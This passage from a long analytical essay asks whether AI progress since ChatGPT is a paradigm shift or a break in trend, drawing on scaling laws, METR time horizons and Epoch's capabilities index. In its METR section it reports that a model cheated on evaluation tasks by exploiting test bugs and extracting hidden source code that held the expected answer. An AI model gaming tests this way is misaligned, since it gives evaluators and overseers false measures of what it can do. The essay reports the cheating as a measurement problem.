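This is partly right. Old translation programs were worse than new ones, not false in the way Ptolemy's theory was, and both camps could see which program was better by translating the same sentences. Researchers can usually compare rival AI methods this way, so incommensurability matters less in AI than it did in astronomy.

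A paradigm can work before it has a theory, as Masterman stressed, and pretrained models are a good example. Thousands of researchers build on them, though nobody knows in any detail how they store what they have learned.

Many language researchers are also scientists who want to know how language works, and their dispute was much more like the ones Kuhn described. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of text can never learn its meaning. Their opponents pointed to what the models could do. No benchmark could settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what would count as understanding. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University called these arguments the "understanding wars".

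### Whether there was a crisis

In Kuhn's original account, a field loses confidence in its old paradigm before it adopts a new one. Language researchers had not lost confidence in theirs in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer paper. Potts says he didn't notice the paper. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers a research team deciding that transformers wouldn't last.

Language researchers' distress came later. Julian Michael, who helped run a survey of their beliefs in summer 2022, thought the field was already in crisis by then, two years after GPT-3. A week after ChatGPT's release, people at the EMNLP conference were asking whether it would be the last of its kind. They were worried about their careers and unfinished dissertations, although no experiment had contradicted their theories.

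Dhar uses bottlenecks in place of anomalies. This works quite well for expert systems, whose builders expected to write down the rules of language and failed over many years. It works less well for the arrival of pretrained models, because training a separate model for each task was expensive but didn't contradict anything researchers believed.

The lack of a crisis is still a weak objection, since Kuhn stopped requiring one in 1969. He also allowed that a new instrument from another specialty could cause a crisis, and something close to that happened in AI. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that chips designed for computer graphics created the conditions in which neural networks could succeed. GPT-3 also came from a company that many language researchers regarded as an outsider.

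Saphra and colleagues also give a reason not to treat researchers' distress as a sign of a new paradigm. In 2005 Franz Och, a translation researcher who had joined Google, showed a conference audience how his system improved as it learned from more text, up to well over a trillion words. It beat every rival by a margin people had thought impossible. According to one of the paper's four authors, who was in the room, established academics panicked about their grant applications and doctoral students despaired over their dissertations. Yet Och had used a method that everyone there already knew. Each doubling of the text raised the system's score by the same amount, and Google could afford to double it more times than its rivals could.

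Translation research survived the panic. By 2013 hardware had become cheaper and software more efficient, and an academic group with modest equipment won the annual contest for translation into English. The paradigm shift followed soon, about ten years after the panic. Neural systems swept the contests within about two years, Google Translate switched to them in 2016, and research on the statistical approach quickly faded.

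Like Och's system, ChatGPT was a scaled-up version of a known method, and the despair it caused is equally poor evidence of a new paradigm. But Och's system was narrower. It only translated, and Google Translate at first offered it only between Arabic and English. McCoy told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT had made whole types of research, not just individual projects, uninteresting or impractical for academics.

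### The continuous line from n-grams to transformers

A more serious objection is that language models have a long and gradual history. The oldest kind, the n-gram model, goes back to Claude Shannon in 1948. It estimates the probability of a word by counting. For sequences of three words,

p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁) = count(wᵢ₋₂ wᵢ₋₁ wᵢ) ÷ count(wᵢ₋₂ wᵢ₋₁).

If "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in a body of text and "cup of tea" 300 times, the probability of "tea" after "cup of" is 0.3. The model ignores everything before "cup" and, without some correction, assigns zero probability to combinations that don't appear in the text.

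A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far, in the form of a list of numbers:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, wᵢ).

Here hᵢ is the summary after word i, and f is a function whose weights the network learns. The network predicts the next word from the summary. In principle it can use all the preceding text, but the summary has limited room, and the computer has to process the words in order. In 2014 translation researchers added a mechanism called attention, which lets the network use every word of the original sentence and give each one a weight. The transformer of 2017 kept attention and dropped the running summary, so during training a computer can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips.

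All these models estimate the same thing, the probability of the next word. Steady improvement with scale was not unique to transformers either. In December 2017 researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported that the error of recurrent language models fell along a power law as the training data grew, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same proportion.

Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen told Quanta Magazine that large language models were not a paradigm shift, because the premise has been the same since 2013. That year, researchers began to use word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They hoped that what a program learned from a large amount of text would help it with other tasks, and people who use pretrained models hope for the same thing.

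This history shows that ChatGPT developed from earlier work, and it suggests that a plot of prediction error might show no break. The field could still have changed its paradigm, because a paradigm includes what people do with the parts as well as the parts themselves. Copernicus, for example, built his system out of the same kind of circles as Ptolemy. In 2005 a language model was one component of a translation system, where it helped to choose the most fluent of several candidate sentences. By 2023 it was the whole system, and people in most branches of the field began their work with a language model.

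The change is hard to date because it was gradual. Computer-vision researchers switched to deep networks after 2012, and translation researchers did so between about 2014 and 2016. Most other language researchers adopted pretrained models between 2018 and 2022. Kuhn thought a typical scientific community had perhaps a hundred members, and a field of nearly 18,000 authors contains many such groups. The change is better described as a series of small revolutions, in which each group adopted much the same new exemplar, than as a single revolution in November 2022.

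### Reasoning models and agents

Since 2024 companies have trained language models to reason at length and to work as agents. Whether this is another paradigm depends partly on how often one expects paradigms to change. Gururaja and colleagues gave their interviewees no definition of the term, and many used it for changes of method that happen every few years. They described a cycle that starts when an important paper appears and people rush to apply its method to every task they can think of. Gururaja and colleagues call this the exploit phase. When the easy results run out, researchers explore the method's flaws and look for alternatives until somebody makes the next breakthrough. Kuhn would call most of this normal science. In 2023 several interviewees already regarded "ChatGPT for X" as low-status exploit work.

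Three years later Kyle Roth, who came to AI through natural language processing, described a field that was still doing it. Roth (2026), in *AI research is dead, long live AI*, estimates that easily half of AI papers now present a new "agent pipeline", a set of prompts that gets an existing model to do some human task. Roth says researchers believe they already have artificial general intelligence, at least in a weak sense, and now only need to apply it everywhere. If ChatGPT was a Kuhnian revolution, Roth writes, then this is the new normal science, and it is incredibly boring. Roth's own field, the paper argues, has been "completely hollowed out and replaced by three LLMs in a trenchcoat".

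Roth dislikes the change, and "half" is an impression rather than a count. Karimov and colleagues confirm that work on agents grew very fast, but not that it makes up half of all papers. The boredom supports the Kuhnian reading, because Kuhn expected most research to be puzzle-solving with a known method. Roth describes a community that agrees on its exemplar and is applying it.

There is still a case for a further shift. To train a reasoning model, developers need problems whose answers a computer can check, so the central puzzle moves from predicting text to constructing tasks and reliable checks. Such work could become a new exemplar. Agents may also change who does the research. Karimov and colleagues attribute the flood of new papers partly to language models, which can now automate research, including the writing.

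The case for a paradigm change is weak for most language researchers, who still take a company's model as given and look for uses or flaws, much as they did in 2023. It is stronger for the much smaller group who train the leading models, and Kuhn had groups of that size in mind. But their employers keep much of the work secret, so outsiders can't compare their methods before and after 2024 as they can for the rest of the field. As of December 2026, these developers still started from a network trained to predict text. Abandoning that starting point would be a clearer sign of a new paradigm.

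## Do measured capabilities show a break in trend?

Language researchers have changed how they work, but the systems they study could have kept improving at the old rate. Language models' error in predicting text has fallen along a smooth curve for years. But most measures of the work they can do have risen faster since 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models. The change looks like a steeper trend with a modest jump at its start. The evidence is strongest in programming and mathematics and much weaker elsewhere.

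### The scaling law

The case for continuity rests mainly on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to the resources its developers put into training it. In the simplest version,

L = E + kC^(−α).

Here L is the average error per word, C is the computing power used in training, and k and α are numbers that researchers fit to the data. E is a floor, the error that even a perfect model would make because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, kC^(−α), is the reducible error.

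With α = 0.05, a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible error would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. If a model has an error of 2.2 and the floor is 1.7, ten times the computing power would lower the error only to about 2.15.

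The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Their measurements fell on straight lines on logarithmic charts across more than seven powers of ten in computing power. They fitted these lines without a floor, though they expected the improvement to level off eventually. They also advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for a bigger model.

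Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that a model and its training text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion and had needed about as much computing power to train. They fitted the formula

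L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text and E is about 1.69. If a developer divides the computing power between N and D in the best way, this formula implies an α of about 0.15. Ten times the computing power then removes about 30% of the reducible error, not 11%. Much of the difference arises because Hoffmann and colleagues subtracted a floor first and Kaplan and colleagues did not, so an exponent means little without the floor that goes with it.

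Both papers are now out of date. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data behind the second formula, found that the published numbers fitted the data poorly, and estimated the floor at about 1.82. Developers have also stopped following the recipe, and often train small models on far more text than it recommends because small models cost less to run.

A bigger change is that since 2024 developers have used growing amounts of computing power for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason longer before they answer. The formula covers only pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) found that the gains from reinforcement learning follow an S-shaped curve, with a ceiling that depends on the training method.

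The continuity argument is strong as an account of pretraining. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the curve relates error to computing power, not to time, so a company that suddenly used a hundred times as much computing power would stay on the curve even as its models' error fell abruptly. The curve also doesn't show how much more useful work a model can do when its error falls by 11%.

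### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its unit, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and records how long they need. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

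p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with an 8-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 2-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be the time for which an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The horizon also hides how much an agent's success varies among tasks that take people similar amounts of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours,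 never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Horizons grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, according to a summary on the website Globaia. That is about fifteen doublings in seven years. By then the strongest models could do nearly everything in METR's set of tasks, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites an article in The Information.

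The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. The first four rows below come from figures METR (2026) published in January, and the last comes from Faisal.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original tasks, all years | 196 days |
| Enlarged set of tasks, all years | 197 days |
| Original tasks, from 2023 | 165 days |
| Enlarged set of tasks, from 2023 | 131 days |
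| November 2026 update | about 110 days |

Every row describes exponential growth, so the dispute is over whether the exponential has become steeper. The recent record suggests it has. If the leading horizon had kept doubling every seven months (METR's original estimate) from GPT-5's level in August 2025, it would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 41 hours, roughly a working week. That is four times as long, or two seven-month doublings, so the best models were a little over a year ahead of the old trend.

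Measured capabilities seem to have risen without a sudden jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Companies had by then greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but he saw no sudden jump, though he had thought one possible.

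Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, though. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. As the table shows, this shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so not all of the difference between 165 days and 110 reflects a change in the models.

The individual horizons are much less certain than the chart suggests. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, ran from 5 hours to 66. An analysis by METR (2026) shows how easily its central estimate of 12 hours could move. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and when the analyst changed the data so that it passed everything under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this was a strictly better performance.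 The early failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would double, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave its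 harder tasks to stronger people. If so, it has recorded those tasks as shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model tested with the same setup, and found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how those attempts were scored. Counting them as failures is defensible, since the model did not solve the task, but it might have solved it if cheating had been impossible.

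The faster exponential growth may not last. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Spending on reinforcement learning started from a low base, so companies could multiply it many times within their existing budgets. Once it makes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the total. The reasoning is sensible, but METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown so far.

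The trend also does not cover all kinds of work. Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, and the agents it tested did worse on messier ones. The November update added tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling is therefore a finding about one family of tasks. The results on judgement tasks don't show that the trend has stalled, because nobody gave the same tasks to the models of 2023.

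### Epoch AI's capabilities index

A benchmark is no use for following a trend once every strong model gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this by linking many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve,

expected score = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is a model's ability, b is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is its steepness. Different benchmarks suit different generations of models, but they overlap enough for a single fit to place all the models on one scale. Epoch sets that scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. The numbers mean nothing on their own. When Epoch launched the index, though, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

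Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in data that ended in December 2025. It took the highest score to date at each point since 2021 and fitted two straight lines, which met at the date that gave the best fit. That date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Two lines fitted better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. But only 17 models had ever held the record, so the estimate was imprecise. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

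That interval ends before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, which counts against the view that they caused the acceleration. The early date may be an artifact of the method. Because the two lines had to meet, a sudden jump in September would have moved the estimated bend to an earlier date. Progress may also have already begun to speed up for other reasons.

A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a sudden jump in capabilities. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following six months. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the capabilities index, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described those three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and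 then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data do not establish that there was a sharp break.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the result would fit the idea that progress sped up mainly where developers trained for it. But the test had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a break could easily have gone undetected.

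By September 2026 Epoch AI put the two rates at 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for reasoning models. The initial jump between its published trend lines was small. In mid-September 2024 the new line was at 137.3 and the old one at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6. That was within the range Epoch would have expected for the next record under the old trend, so the score alone would not have shown a break in trend. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December, well above the range. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, was about three years ahead of the old line. About a quarter of that lead came from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope.

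The new line has continued to fit the data since. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, about what Epoch's line gives for late September 2026.

A second acceleration may have occurred inside Anthropic. METR studied the company's research in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Its estimate was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't check the figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that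 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Epoch's public scores only hint at the same thing, and the size of the change depends on where one divides the period. The record rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro held it, and by about 18 a year from then until June 2026. If the division comes six weeks later, at the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the rates are 14 and 17. Someone looking for a second break could make it look twice as large by choosing the earlier date.

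Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Claiming that AI is accelerating requires a scale on which every one-point gain is the same amount of improvement, as every degree is for temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Epoch designed its index so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this equivalence follows from the formula Epoch chose, and nobody has observed it.

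The objection is right about gradual acceleration, because stretching one end of a scale can turn a curve into a straight line or the reverse. But a sudden jump or a sharp change in slope would remain after any smooth change of scale. Epoch's evidence comes from about two dozen record-holding models, too few to tell a sharp change in slope from a gradual one. The comparison between measures is still useful evidence. METR counts hours of human work and Epoch combines test scores, yet Epoch's 14 points a year, at 5 points per doubling, implies a doubling every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's 131 days. This agreement is less impressive because both measures rely heavily on programming.

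A high index score is also weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### The Remote Labor Index

The sharpest rise has come on a test of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, using projects that freelancers had completed for clients in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% thirteen months later.

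This is strong evidence of rapid progress. It also partly answers the complaint that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer, because people judge these results and most of the fields are far from programming. But it can't establish a break in trend, because the first published scores were close to zero and the index has no earlier trend for comparison. If agents had improved a great deal in 2023 and 2024 without quite satisfying a client, the index would not have shown it.

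It is also unclear whether the rise was steady or sudden, because the answer depends on the scale. In percentage points, the last step, from the previous Fable model's 17.9% to Fable 5.2's 41.3%, added 23 points, compared with 15 for all the progress before it. In odds, the number of successes for each failure, most of the gain came earlier, with an 8.5-fold rise from the first agent to the previous Fable model and a 3.2-fold rise from there to Fable 5.2.

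A client cares about the percentage of tasks passed, since the odds are of no practical use to them. Someone asking whether the underlying technology has changed pace might reasonably prefer the odds, because steady improvement in ability produces an S-shaped curve in the pass rate, which rises slowly at first and fastest around 50%. Both choices are legitimate, and researchers have argued about this choice since 2022.

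### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples from several families of models. On a set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored near zero, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. The prediction error of the same models fell smoothly as their size increased. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Many people took this to mean that a large enough model might suddenly be able to do almost anything.

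Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from how researchers scored the models. For example, a 100-step answer might earn credit only if every step is right. If each step independently has the same chance p of being right, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
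|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 90% |

The error per step falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next. That error forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale, while a plot of correct answers stays flat and then jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, they found that the small models scored slightly above zero. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, one giving credit only for an exact match and the other only for ranking the right option first. They also made "emergent abilities" appear in image-processing networks by inventing measures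 harsh enough to produce them.

This explains many of the famous graphs well, but the word "mirage" is too strong, because people often need the whole task done correctly. A program with one wrong line may not run, a mathematical proof with one false step proves nothing, and a freelancer who delivers most of a building plan doesn't get paid. Someone who hires an agent for a 100-step job will notice the difference between a 0.003% and a 37% chance of success, even if accuracy per step improved at the expected rate.

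The same arithmetic gives a simple account of METR's trend. With accuracy p per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a job of n steps when pⁿ = ½, which gives

n = ln ½ ÷ ln p.

For the three accuracies in the table, n is about 7, 69 and 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets a model complete a job about ten times as long, so if errors per step fall exponentially, horizons grow exponentially. A model can therefore look nearly perfect on short questions and still have a lot of room to improve. Sinha and colleagues make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and all the necessary facts, and measured only how long the models could continue without a mistake. They also found that the independence assumption fails, because models made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context, though this effect was much weaker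 in reasoning models. An agent that tests and repairs its work does better than the formula predicts.

Some abilities still appear suddenly when the measure gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports that, even with such measures, models performed no better than chance on some tasks until their prediction error fell below a threshold, which was about the same for models of different sizes. An ability can therefore start late even though the scaling law is smooth, and one can use the law to predict when it will start only if one also knows the threshold.

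Wei and colleagues' original worry has held up best on prediction. An analyst who already has the results can usually find a measure that makes them look smooth. But to forecast an ability, the analyst has to choose the measure in advance and know how accurate each step must be for the whole task to succeed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable line in only 39% of the cases examined, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern.

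The models of 2026 are just as uneven. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index, but Lee reports that it trails 164 to 167 on software engineering and set a record of 170 in mathematics. A forecaster who knew in advance that the leading model would score 166 on the general index would not have known which of these skills would advance most. METR's doubling time has the same limitation. It gives a fair idea of the length of programming task that the models of 2027 will be able to finish, but not of when one of them will design an evaluation that METR's staff would use.

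## When does more of the same become a difference in kind?

The measurements show how much better new models are than old ones, but not whether they are a new sort of thing. People who doubt that anything fundamental has happened often rely on a short argument:

1. AI's recent gains come from enlarging one recipe, a neural network trained to predict text.
2. Enlarging a recipe changes only the degree of what it produces.
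3. So nothing qualitative has changed.

People on the other side argue that today's systems differ in kind from earlier ones because they do things the earlier ones couldn't do at all.

### Whether there was only one recipe

The first premise fits the years up to 2022 quite well. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described GPT-3 as pretty much just a bigger GPT-2. The premise fits later years less well. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists the landmark discoveries behind current language models. Two of them, reinforcement learning from people's preferences (2022) and reasoning at length before answering (2024), came after GPT-3. Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast for reasoning models as for the older kind.

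These changes go beyond size, because training with automatic checks can reward a model for a right answer that nobody has ever written down.

A defender of the premise could describe the recipe more broadly, as neural networks plus more computing power, so that it covers everything since 2012. But a broader recipe makes the second premise less plausible, because AlexNet and Claude Fable 5.2 would both be products of it, and few people would say that labelling photographs and repairing software differ only in degree.

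### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The second premise is a general claim about size, and physics has well-understood counterexamples to it. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and work out everything else.

He began with ammonia, whose molecule has one nitrogen atom on top of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The laws of physics don't favour either side of the triangle, and the nitrogen atom slips back and forth between them, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does this at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still and should do it in theory, but nobody had seen it happen at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the sugars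 that living things make all spiral in the same direction and never flip. In some crystals, a lopsided arrangement of electric charge would last longer than the age of the universe.

The laws are the same throughout the series, and only the size and weight of the system change. Yet a fixed orientation is a lasting property only of molecules at the large, heavy end. Physicists call this broken symmetry. The change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, which real ones approach. Anderson also thought that each new level needs its own concepts. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone explained it.

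So the second premise is false as a general rule. This doesn't show that enlarging a language model has produced a difference in kind, because adding more to many things, such as heaps of sand, mostly just makes them bigger. Anderson warned that there might be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and truly complex ones. Physicists can say which symmetry a crystal breaks, but nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Many supposedly emergent abilities also appear sudden because of how researchers scored them.

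Anderson closed with a story in which F. Scott Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us, and Ernest Hemingway replies, "Yes, they have more money." Anderson told it as an example of quantity becoming quality, though people usually tell it as a put-down of Fitzgerald.

### New abilities and old mechanisms

The evidence for the opposite view is that the agents of 2026 routinely find a fault in a large program, repair it and test the repair, which GPT-3 could not do. But a difference of degree can produce a new ability without a change in mechanism. For example, a small rise in accuracy per step can turn a model that almost never finishes a long job into one that usually does.

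This reply shows that a new ability doesn't require a new mechanism, but not that the mechanism is the old one. To find that out, researchers would have to work out what the network computes, which so far they can do only in part. Some sceptics are still confident that nothing new is going on. An article published by the University of Sydney (2026) argues that in people intelligence comes before language, whereas in language models language is the intelligence and "there's nothing underneath". That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the way the models learn. To predict the answer to a sum that isn't in the training text, a network has to do something that works like addition.

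Which threshold matters depends on who is asking. An employer who needs software repaired has no reason to care whether the mechanism has changed, but a forecaster does, because if it hasn't, there is reason to expect the old limits to return at some larger size.

### AI as normal technology

The most influential case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It does not rely on the deflationary argument. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, rather than something like a separate species. They use the word to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it. A normal technology can still be important in their sense, as electricity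 and the internet are.

Their argument depends on separating four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use them, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected the large economic effects to take decades even if the models improved quickly. In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that people were coming round to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5. The delays they had in mind come from outside the models. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

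Someone could therefore accept that recent AI progress involves a new paradigm, a trend break and a difference in kind, and still agree with them. This also makes their view hard to test, and they concede that many readers find it almost tautological.

In 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said it holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as the example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The newer version is better because Narayanan names something that would count against it.

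In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI a transformative technology in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR found much the same limit when it asked models to design evaluations.

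A critical essay, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it is no reason to think the view is false.

### Sutton, LeCun and Marcus on the next paradigm

Several well-known researchers think the paradigm shift is still to come. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that current models use and repeat human knowledge but cannot discover any of their own. 金 (2026) reports his reasons in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. The models have no goal or reward by which to judge their actions, and they have difficulty checking whether a statement is true. The supply of good human data is also running out. Sutton wants machines to learn from their own actions, as AlphaGo did in the board game Go and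 AlphaProof did in mathematics. He also called current AI very useful.

This is a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't fit the models that companies have since trained by reinforcement learning, which do receive a reward. AlphaProof itself started from a pretrained language model. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are new knowledge by any ordinary standard.

A narrower objection still holds. The reward comes only during training, and the weights normally stay fixed afterwards, so an agent that has done a job for a month hasn't learned it as a new employee would have. Sutton stressed this in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has a stake in the question, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. But in an interview with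 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he said that although the last eight years had disappointed him, the arrival of agents was a turning point.

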